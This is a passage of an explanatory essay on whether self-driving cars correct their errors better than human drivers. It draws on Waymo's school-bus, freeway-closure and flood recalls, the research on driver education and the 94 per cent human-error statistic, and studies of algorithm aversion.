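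If only miles driven by the current software version count as evidence of its safety, frequent updates make it impossible to collect enough. A company that drives two million miles a week and releases new software every month gives each version fewer than nine million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the company could conclude only that the version's death rate is below about 34 per 100 million miles, which is about 30 times the human rate. Updating less often would give each version more miles, but known faults would stay in the cars longer.

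Koopman and his co-authors also doubted that driving would reveal enough of the faults, because they expected many types of failure, most of them rare. Adams's findings at IBM are consistent with this view.

### What carries over to a new version

Developers do not claim that approval of an old version covers a new one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* treats readiness as a decision about a specific configuration of the system in a specific deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), also from Waymo, describes that decision as an assessment of the risk that remains in each new deployment. Koopman and his co-authors similarly accepted arguments that combine road testing with rigorous engineering analysis.

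They reply that much of what a company learns does not depend on any one version. The company keeps its scenario library through every update, so it can test a new version on the situations where earlier ones failed. It also keeps its training data, and the *ContinualDrive* results suggest that even a few hundred old examples per group can prevent much of the damage from retraining. An update to the planner does not change the brakes, the sensors or the maps.

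Engineers in other fields rely on a similar argument when they improve a product in small steps, because each new design differs little from a proven one. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this works as well for software, since nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Retraining makes the problem worse. Yan and colleagues found that even when the design and training data are identical, a new network is typically not close to the old one unless developers enforce that closeness.

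A company can also point to its record of successful releases. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer starts out knowing nothing about a development process and then sees *n* successes and no failures, the expected probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty good updates in a row, that is about 95 per cent, which is encouraging but still leaves a 1 in 22 chance that the next update is bad.

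A new version can quickly build its own record on common kinds of crash. Waymo's cars have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for the human benchmark. Suppose the company raises an alarm whenever a new version has five or more injury crashes in its first two million miles. If the update had made the cars as bad as average drivers, the alarm would go off about 87 per cent of the time. If the new version were as good as the old one, it would go off only about 1 per cent of the time. Waymo's long record of few injuries is therefore good evidence about its next version, because a serious decline would show up within a week or two of full service. This kind of alarm is not possible for deaths, or for a fault that appears only when a particular kind of bus stops on a particular kind of road.

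In those cases, outsiders have to judge the company by how its earlier fixes turned out. Koopman asked how anyone could trust Waymo's next announcement of a fix after the company had, by his count, failed twice to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. The general form of the same formula gives a third attempt a one in four chance of success. That estimate is too low if the engineers learned something from the first two attempts, but the company would have to show what they learned.

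## What happened after Waymo's fixes: school buses, closed freeways and floods

Waymo's trouble with school buses began in August 2025 with a software update that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses. According to the recall report Waymo sent to NHTSA, after the update the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. If that account is right, the behaviour was new and Waymo's checks failed to catch it, which settles a question Koopman raised at the time.

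Waymo first released the software on 20 August but did not bring it to most of the fleet until mid-September. It did not find the fault during this gradual rollout. The first known incident, which Waymo identified later, happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the bus's extended stop arm.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

News reports showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta on the same date. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought there had very likely been earlier incidents.

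During October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing stopped buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. It reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. After the telephone pole crash in Phoenix, Waymo had needed only sixteen days to update its fleet.

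The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and its police send a $300 ticket to the owner of any car they confirm passed one illegally. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

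Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that the updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working. That conclusion was premature, because some cars may not have received the hotfix until 17 November. Waymo's assurance was premature too. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but the company refused.

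Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December that Waymo would file a recall, though the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo claimed that the new software had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The recall covered 3,067 cars.

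Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, so its explanation does not cover at least seven of the district's 19 violations. Some of those may have happened before the faulty release reached the cars, and others may have had a different cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, complained in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. The fault in the recall matches cars stopping and then leaving too early, but not cars failing to stop.

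### Violations after the update

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different makers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Waymo described the session as collecting data on different patterns of lights. It may well have been useful for that, but it was far too short to show that the problem was gone. If each run took two minutes, the two cars could have made about 240 runs. Since *n* tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*, even 240 runs without a failure would have shown only that the cars passed a stopped bus less than about once in 80 encounters.

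The violations continued. *Waymo school buses probe* mentions one on 1 December, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB reports another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. With the first 19, these make 25, matching the total up to 10 February in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*.

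Six violations therefore came after every car had the hotfix, so the update did not stop the cars from passing school buses. It may have made them do so less often. The first 19 violations came over about 13 weeks of school, or 1.5 a week. The next six came over about nine weeks, allowing for holidays, or 0.7 a week. If the update had changed nothing, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence of an improvement, but the result fell far short of what the district had been promised.

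### The wrong answer of 12 January

The NTSB's preliminary account of the violation on 12 January suggests one reason the failures continued after the fix. At 7.55 a.m., a school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of a street with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. While the Waymo car waited for a remote agent's answer, a fourth car passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. After the agent answered incorrectly, the Waymo car drove past the bus, and a car behind followed. Five of the six vehicles that passed had human drivers.

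The Waymo car did better than the drivers around it until the agent replied. It stopped, stayed stopped and sent the agent the right question. The fault that Waymo recalled in December, in which the software itself determines that the car is in the way, does not seem to have been involved. The same failure happened on the road, but the agent's reply caused it.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent got it wrong. Waymo could have prevented the error with a rule that no remote answer may send a car past an extended stop arm, but a car that met a broken-down bus with its arm stuck out might then wait there indefinitely. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked what criteria the software or a remote agent used to decide that a car could go past a stopped school bus.

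### Whether ticketed drivers learned faster than Waymo

By mid-January, the district had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, 24 of them to Waymo's cars. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, accepted that this looked like "a small drop in the bucket". But he told Fox 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. This implies that people learn from one ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept committing violations after two dozen.

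The 98 per cent figure is weak evidence that people learn, because most drivers do not get a ticket in any given semester, whether or not they have had one before. Greater Austin has about 2.1 million vehicles, so 7,000 violations is one for every 300 vehicles. An average driver therefore had a better than 99 per cent chance of avoiding a ticket that semester. Drivers who had already received one did worse, since 2 per cent of them received another. They probably drive past school buses more often than most people, or care less about stopping.

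The tickets may still have worked, since perhaps 5 per cent of those drivers would have offended again without them. To find out, the district would have to compare ticketed drivers with similar drivers who illegally passed a bus but weren't ticketed, which is difficult because its cameras catch nearly everyone.

Pickford's comparison also treats Waymo as one driver. Tickets go to the registered owner, and Waymo owned just over 100 cars in Austin, according to School Transportation News. A plumbing company with 100 vans would also collect more repeat tickets than a family with one car. This makes the two figures hard to compare, but it does not excuse Waymo, which can change how all its cars behave.

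Jim Harris, a columnist for School Transportation News, compared individual cars instead. By 10 February, about one ordinary vehicle in 263 had passed a school bus illegally, compared with one Waymo car in four, so Waymo's rate was about 65 times as high. But robotaxis are on the road all day. In October 2025, each Waymo car was driving about 1,000 miles a week, more than four times as much as someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

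A comparison per mile corrects for this, but Waymo's mileage in Austin during those months has to be estimated. A hundred cars driving 1,000 miles a week would have covered about 2.5 million miles between mid-August and 10 February. Waymo reports 21 million miles for Austin up to June 2026, which suggests a higher figure for those months, perhaps 7 million. Between 400 and 1,200 average drivers would cover these distances in the same time. At the rate for ordinary vehicles, they would have had two to five violations in total, compared with 25 for Waymo's cars.

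This calculation is still unfair to Waymo, because much of the driving in greater Austin is on freeways or in suburbs that the district's buses do not serve. If only a fifth of people's miles were on streets where they could meet one of these buses, the expected number would rise to between eight and 23. Waymo's cars were probably worse per mile than people, but their rate could be anywhere from about the same as people's to about 15 times as high.

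| Comparison | People | Waymo | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all violations | More than 99% | About 0.3% | Finding where most of the danger to children comes from |
| Per owner | About 98% had no second ticket | 24 tickets | Judging whether an owner stopped offending after a warning |
| Per car | 1 in 263 | 1 in 4 | Deciding which vehicles to watch |
| Per mile | 2 to 23 violations over Waymo's mileage | 25 violations | Predicting what happens if robotaxis replace human drivers |
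| Per stopped bus encountered | Unknown | Unknown | Judging how well each handles a stopped bus |

The last comparison would be the most informative about driving ability, but neither Waymo's rate nor the human rate is public. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The human rate cannot be calculated from the district's cameras, because they record the drivers who pass a bus but not those who wait behind it. Waymo has claimed to perform better than human drivers around school buses, and its safety board considered how often people pass them before deciding on the recall, but the recall report includes neither rate.

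The district's complaint against Waymo as the cars' owner is fair. The company had letters, videos and a day of testing with the district's own buses, and its cars were still passing buses in January. But the 98 per cent figure gives almost no support to the wider claim that people learn from mistakes and machines do not.

### Closed freeways

The freeway failures also recurred, after a longer gap. Waymo filed two versions of the June recall report with NHTSA, which give the dates of the spring incidents. Rivers took the autumn incidents from the documents for the November recall.

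| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures for recognising closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway driving, filed a recall and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Service continued |
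| 9 November | Three incidents in closed lanes | California barred Waymo from freeways, and Waymo filed another recall |

With its April measures, Waymo mostly tried to learn in advance which roads would be closed, but a month later seven of its cars still drove between cones. Waymo was by then offering freeway rides to the public in several cities. It suspended them in places including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to daily.dev's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones*. Hawkins, in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns*, described customers opening the app to find the freeway option gone.

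This fault was much older than the school-bus one. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been in the cars for four years before the recall. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years, but the company only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). With more freeway driving, the cars met more closed lanes, and within six months the fault had appeared repeatedly.

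Waymo told NHTSA that, along with the new software in June, it had given remote agents more ability to help a car that got into a construction zone. Freeway service resumed from 25 June, and the first incident in the November recall happened 14 weeks later, on 1 October. Until then, the fix would have seemed to have worked.

The gap is less reassuring when the incidents are counted by closure instead of by car. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, so the 13 spring incidents may have come from as few as three or four closures that the software misinterpreted. A fault that appears at three or four closures in five weeks can easily go unseen for a while until another difficult closure comes up. Alternatively, the June fix may have worked and a later release may have undone part of it. Waymo has attributed the November recall only to unusual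 circumstances, which fits either explanation.

Press accounts differ on when the last incidents happened. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported three cars in a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and a confrontation with the police on Interstate 280 the next day. Rivers's summary of the recall documents dates a group of three incidents to 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, placed the Burlingame closure in the previous week, which fits the 9 November date. That date is probably correct, though three cars could also have entered another closure on 5 November.

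In the Interstate 280 incident, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to overtake, moving briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The car had failed to interpret the officers' actions rather than to detect cones, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles counted the incident together with the Burlingame incursion. From 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had followed the corrective actions of May.

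Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and pointed out that nobody had been hurt, but it took its cars off freeways in all other states. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, including those with its newer, sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways while engineers work on a permanent one.

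Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for the way its cars respond to police officers and others directing traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, a car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had finished the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, as it had with the school buses. Whether the update keeps working will only become clear after the cars have passed through more junctions where officers are directing traffic.

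The freeway case is stronger evidence of a failed fix than the school-bus case, because the cars repeated the recalled behaviour, entering closed lanes and continuing to drive. Nobody outside Waymo can judge whether the June software made this less common, or by how much, without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly between June and November.

### Floods

Waymo did not at first try to fix how its cars drive when they meet floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove in anyway.

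This resembles Templeton's errors of deciding, which he expected to be the easy ones to remove for good. But the right action depends on the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. A car that stopped for every puddle would block traffic whenever it rained.

Waymo changed the limits on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and called these limits an interim remedy while it developed a final one. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

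Waymo can impose limits like these in hours instead of weeks, and they cannot cause a regression, but the company has to predict where the water will be. Later in May, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and San Antonio over flooded roads, which suggests the narrower limits had not been enough. Pulling back the cars did not fully work in the November storm in the Bay Area either.

Keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain also means they gain no driverless experience in it. The freeway restriction has the same drawback, which Waymo is trying to reduce by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

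### What the recall query could settle

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo's school bus fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, but it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

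NHTSA's reason for opening it was that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reported from the filing. The Austin tickets alone don't account for that majority. At most 11 of the 25 violations up to February came after the update was complete, and that assumes all five that the district's lawyers dated after 5 November came after 17 November. NHTSA must therefore know of other incidents, from later months, other cities, or cases in which nobody issued a ticket.

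The cars may have become safer even if most of the incidents came after the fix. The faulty release was widespread for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. Suppose it had found 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the 32 or so weeks of school that followed. Then 60 per cent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half, even as the fleet grew. The actual numbers are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates.

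Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) reported the same claim in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the claim is complete, it matters a good deal, because at the pace of December and January, Waymo's cars would have received about 15 more tickets in Austin alone between March and early November, and the chance of getting none by luck would be negligible. The absence of tickets is stronger evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras, than it would be in a city where an officer has to see the violation. But an incident does not always lead to a ticket, and the first one that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not.

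If the improvement since March is real, it might have come from further software changes, better instructions to remote agents, or both. In that case, the third or fourth attempt would have worked rather than the recall's remedy. Repeated attempts are a reasonable way to fix a hard problem, but that is not what Waymo told the district in November 2025.

NHTSA is better placed than anyone else to explain these incidents. In its letter of December 2025, it asked for the software version in each incident, the time of any request for remote help, an explanation of the car's decision, and the number of stopped buses each car had encountered. With similar information up to the present, investigators could separate the incidents into three groups. In some, the updated software may still have decided that the car was in the way of the bus, which would mean that the remedy was inadequate. In others,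 a remote agent may have given a wrong answer, as on 12 January. The rest may involve cars that never recognised the bus or its signals, which would suggest a fault that the recall did not cover.

The proportions affect what to expect from the next fix. If almost none of the later incidents belong to the first group, Waymo removed the fault it had described, and the failures continued because several faults led to the same illegal manoeuvre. If most of them do, its engineers misjudged either the cause or the repair and did not discover the mistake in testing. Whichever group was largest, NHTSA could use the number of times Waymo's cars encountered school buses to calculate how quickly the failure rate fell. To judge whether the cars are better than people at stopping for school buses, it would also need a count of the drivers who wait.

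## Whether human driving errors really keep recurring

The idea that machines learn from their mistakes but people don't includes two claims about human drivers. The first is that a driver who makes an error keeps making it. The second is that drivers as a group keep making the same errors, even if each driver improves. Each claim needs its own evidence, because roads can become much safer without anyone driving better.

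### Whether one driver learns

Most people crash less as they get older. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, noted that drivers aged 17 to 21 held 7 per cent of British licences but made up 13 per cent of the drivers in injury crashes. That is about twice the rate of older licence holders. Some of the improvement comes from practice and some from growing up, and the two are hard to separate in crash statistics.

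Deliberate teaching has been much less effective. Roberts and Kwan found no evidence that driver education in schools reduced crashes, and some evidence that it led teenagers to get their licences sooner, which puts more beginners on the road. For people who already have licences, Cochrane's *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road* summarises a review of 24 randomised trials, 20 of which tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records.

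Drivers who took a course committed about 4 per cent fewer traffic offences than those who did not, and had 2 per cent fewer crashes (95 per cent confidence interval, 4 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more). The reviewers thought the trials were poor and found signs of publication bias, so the true benefit may be smaller. Almost all the trials were American, and the search for them ended in 2005, so they don't cover newer methods such as feedback from a device in the car.

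A course may teach less than a frightening near miss does, but researchers cannot assign near misses at random. They can study records of repeat crashes instead, but these mislead in both directions. Suppose 90,000 drivers each have a 3 per cent chance of crashing in a year, another 10,000 have a 13 per cent chance, and nobody ever learns anything. About 4,000 drivers crash in the first year, 2,700 from the safer group and 1,300 from the riskier one. About 250 of those 4,000 crash again in the second year, and the other 3,750 look as if they learned their lesson. The Austin police's figure that 98 per cent of ticketed drivers got no second ticket has the same weakness. But the 4,000 have a 6.25 per cent risk of crashing in the second year, compared with 4 per cent for all drivers, so someone could use the same records to argue that people who crash never learn.

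Drink-driving is clearer evidence that some people repeat an error. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, cited a common estimate that a person has driven drunk 80 times before a first arrest. She took this as a sign of addiction, which needs treatment as well as punishment.

Courts can also order an offender to fit an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting if the driver's breath contains alcohol. In a systematic review, Elder and colleagues (2011) found that re-arrest rates were about two-thirds lower while the device was in the car. After it was removed, the drivers offended about as often as offenders who had never had one, so the interlock had prevented the error without teaching them to avoid it.

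### What the 94 per cent figure measured

Supporters of self-driving cars often say that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The number comes from a US survey described in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018). Between 2005 and 2007, researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample that represented about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, which is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and could not tell in the rest.

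| Driver's critical reason | Share of driver-related crashes |
|---|---|
| Did not notice something in time | 41% |
| Made a bad decision, such as speeding or misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Controlled the car badly | 11% |
| Fell asleep or was otherwise incapacitated | 7% |
| Other | 8% |

NHTSA warned that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. The researchers looked for the last failure before each crash, so they nearly always chose the driver. If someone enters a badly banked curve slightly too fast, skids, and hits a tree that a guard rail would have shielded, the critical reason is the speed. The researchers chose road design as the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, or fewer than one in 2,000. They also inspected vehicles only from the outside. Even so, a Maine resident sent state legislators NHTSA's 2015 version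 of the paper as an argument against vehicle inspections, and wrote in a note that drivers caused 94 per cent of accidents.

Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher at the University of Toronto, traced the problem to the definition of a cause. Studies of crash causes consistently find that the road user was the sole cause of about 65 per cent of crashes and a cause of about 95 per cent. According to UTTRI, the university's transport research institute, Hauer said these studies borrow a test from the law, in which an action is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Almost anything a driver did in the last few seconds passes that test, while almost nothing from earlier does. In *Crash causation and prevention*, Hauer (2020) called the result a "quasi-finding". He would count as a cause anything that would have changed the likelihood or severity of such crashes if it had been different,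 including the missing guard rail.

The figure became more misleading as officials repeated it. In a passage promoting automated vehicles, NHTSA's website stated that 94 per cent of serious crashes were "due to human error". Homendy objected in January 2022 that this "relieves everybody else of responsibility they have for improving safety", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed the figure within days.

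Koopman objected in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* that the 94 per cent includes drivers who merely failed to avoid a crash that something else had started, and that a self-driving car will have to cope with the same burst tyres and sudden swerves. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, accepted that human error plays a part in about nine crashes in ten but, like Cummings, expected automation to shift some of that error to the designers.

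IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimates from the survey's case files that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of the crashes if they saw better than people and never got drunk or sleepy, but otherwise took the same risks. Errors of perception alone accounted for 23 per cent of the crashes and incapacitation for 10 per cent. To prevent the rest, companies would have to make cars that put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's reported 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes against its human benchmark suggests that its cars avoid many of the other errors too, though the two figures cover different roads and kinds of crash.

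The main problem with using the 94 per cent figure to judge whether driving errors keep recurring is that it is a share of crashes, which could be the same for a million crashes or a hundred. A large US study in 1979 also found that human error probably contributed to about nine crashes in ten. By the time of the later survey, deaths per mile had fallen by more than half, but the share had hardly changed.

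### What makes a whole population safer

Sweden has studied every fatal road crash in depth since the late 1990s. Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, reported that about two-thirds of the deaths followed everyday mistakes by ordinary road users. Deliberate and severe violations played a part in only 13 per cent of deaths in 1998–99 and 18 per cent in 2016–18. The researchers had to judge what counted as severe, and a country with more drink-driving would probably have a higher share. But in Sweden, removing every reckless driver would prevent fewer than one death in five. Lie and Tingvall favour roads and cars that keep ordinary mistakes from killing people, an approach Tingvall helped make Swedish policy as Vision Zero.

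Drivers still misjudge gaps at roundabouts, for example, but people usually survive the crash because both cars are moving slowly and meet at a shallow angle. The same mistake at a junction with traffic lights on a fast road may mean hitting another car side-on at 50 mph.

Enforcement and licensing rules change how often people drive dangerously. Under graduated licensing, beginners may not drive late at night or carry young passengers until they have some experience. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared US states with strong and weak versions of these rules. Wilson and colleagues (2010) reviewed before-and-after studies of speed cameras for Cochrane, and Council and colleagues (2005) examined red-light cameras for the US Federal Highway Administration. Shults and colleagues (2001) reviewed random breath testing, in which police can stop drivers without suspecting them of anything.

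| Measure | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated licensing | US states, 1986–2007 | 26% fewer fatal crashes at age 16, 12% more at age 18 |
| Speed cameras | Before and after, near the cameras | 11–44% fewer fatal and serious crashes |
| Red-light cameras | Before and after, in seven US communities | 25% fewer right-angle crashes, 15% more rear-end crashes |
| Random breath testing | Before and after, median of several studies | About 18% fewer alcohol-related crashes |
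| Roundabouts and median barriers | Older road designs | 80–90% lower risk of death in the relevant crashes |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. Many teenagers avoid graduated licensing by waiting until they are 18, when the restrictions often no longer apply, and the extra crashes at that age cancel much of the gain at 16. Authorities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and some of those places would have improved anyway, just as most of the 4,000 drivers in the earlier example had no crash in the second year. Cameras and breath tests also depend on drivers continuing to expect to be caught. The road designs have the largest effects and need the least cooperation, but each one protects only the place where it is built.

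Seat-belt laws fall between these types because they ask every driver to change one habit but not to drive better. Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA researcher, estimated their effect with a model that combines death records with the agency's studies of each safety technology. His report, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety*, gives the example of 1,000 drivers who would die in frontal crashes in cars built to 1960 standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns would reduce the deaths to 879, adding seat belts would reduce them to 510, and adding airbags to 381, even though every driver would still crash.

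In the model, vehicle safety technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988. This was the largest gain, and it came when US states began to require seat belts. By 2012, the same driver covering the same miles on the same roads was 56 per cent less likely to die than in 1955. The number of lives saved had stalled between 1978 and 1982 because fewer people were wearing belts, so this kind of progress can stop when people's habits get worse.

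Better cars explain only part of the improvement. Kahane estimated that without any of the safety technologies, 49,214 occupants of cars and light trucks would have died in 2012, up from 28,298 in 1960. Americans drove about four times as many miles in 2012, so the death rate per mile would have fallen by more than half even in 1960 cars. Better roads and emergency medicine account for part of that drop, as does the aging of the large post-war generation past its dangerous teenage years. Better driving may also have contributed, but the model cannot isolate its effect.

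### The long fall in deaths per mile

In 1966, about 5.5 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving, according to FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). By 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.10, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) describes as the second lowest since its current records began in 1975. At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 people would have died over the miles Americans drove in 2025, instead of 36,640.

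The latest rate is 1.02, for the first half of 2026, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05. The first-half rate is not comparable with the full-year figure, because the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

The rate fell by an average of 2.7 per cent a year over the whole period, but almost none of that fall came in the last decade. It was 1.08 in 2014, slightly lower than in 2025. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the US transport research group TRIP, shows a jump from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, and to 1.38 in 2021. Cars and roads barely changed between 2019 and 2020, so the jump came mostly from changes in how, when and by whom cars were driven. From 2020 to 2025, total deaths fell, but deaths among pedestrians rose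 by 5 per cent and among cyclists by 29 per cent.

### Comparing the two kinds of correction

Errors are generally harder to correct in a single human driver than in self-driving cars. Experience helps beginners, but driving courses barely reduce crashes, and many drink-drivers reoffend as soon as nothing stops them. A company can correct all its cars at once, although the correction can fall short, as it did in Waymo's school-bus and freeway recalls.

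People still look away, misjudge gaps and fall asleep, but a mile of driving now leads to about a fifth as many deaths as in 1966, so it is misleading to say that errors simply recur for drivers as a whole. That progress did not require each driver to learn, but it was slow, largely because new equipment spreads only as people replace their cars. Most of the safety improvements of the 1960s were standard in new cars from 1968, but the number of lives saved did not reach 4,000 a year until 1978. By contrast, Waymo finished updating its whole fleet two weeks after it began sending out the June software.

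With the slower method, engineers do not need to know in advance which error will happen, as they often do with software fixes. A median barrier stops a car whether its driver was asleep, texting or skidding on ice, and it would also stop a robotaxi with an undiscovered fault. A fix for misread traffic cones may not keep the software from misreading something else.

The human benchmark therefore changes over time. Koopman argued that the fair comparison for a new robotaxi is a new conventional car with the latest safety systems. If the death rate resumed its long-run pace of decline, it would be about a quarter lower by 2036, and a self-driving fleet that had not improved would have lost part of its safety advantage.

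## How people judge errors by machines and by people

Developers of self-driving cars think machines learn from mistakes better than people do, but volunteers in psychological experiments have mostly thought the opposite. This may be one reason the volunteers give up on a machine that errs but keep trusting a person who errs more, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

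Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants read the application details of real former students and predicted each student's success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and then saw the true results, some watched the model's forecasts instead, some did both, and the rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

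Betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Watching a person make forecasts did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the person.

The researchers found the same pattern in further studies with 410, 1,036 and 354 people. In the first two, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the third, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own ability cannot fully explain the pattern. Pride may still contribute, because people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Someone deciding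 whether to give up driving for a robotaxi might therefore be more reluctant than someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi.

Part of the reaction was sensible. In the study of 1,036, people with no practice expected the model to give 30 of the 50 states exactly the right rank, but it got only six right. People who had watched the model expected about 15, so seeing its errors had brought their estimates closer to the truth. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to get about 16 states exactly right and themselves about nine, yet many made the mistake of betting on themselves.

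### Whether machines learn from mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with a person on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equal and 5 meant that the person was much better. Participants rated the person better at learning from mistakes, with average scores between 3.7 and 3.9 in each of the four studies that included the question. Scores for getting better with practice were about the same. Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and at weighing information consistently.

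These ratings reflect the opposite of the engineers' claim. Elon Musk's remark that when one car learns, they all learn would have surprised most of these participants. If a machine will keep making the same error while a person will do better next time, it is reasonable to stop using the machine and forgive the person. Whether the participants' reaction is justified therefore depends on whether that belief is true.

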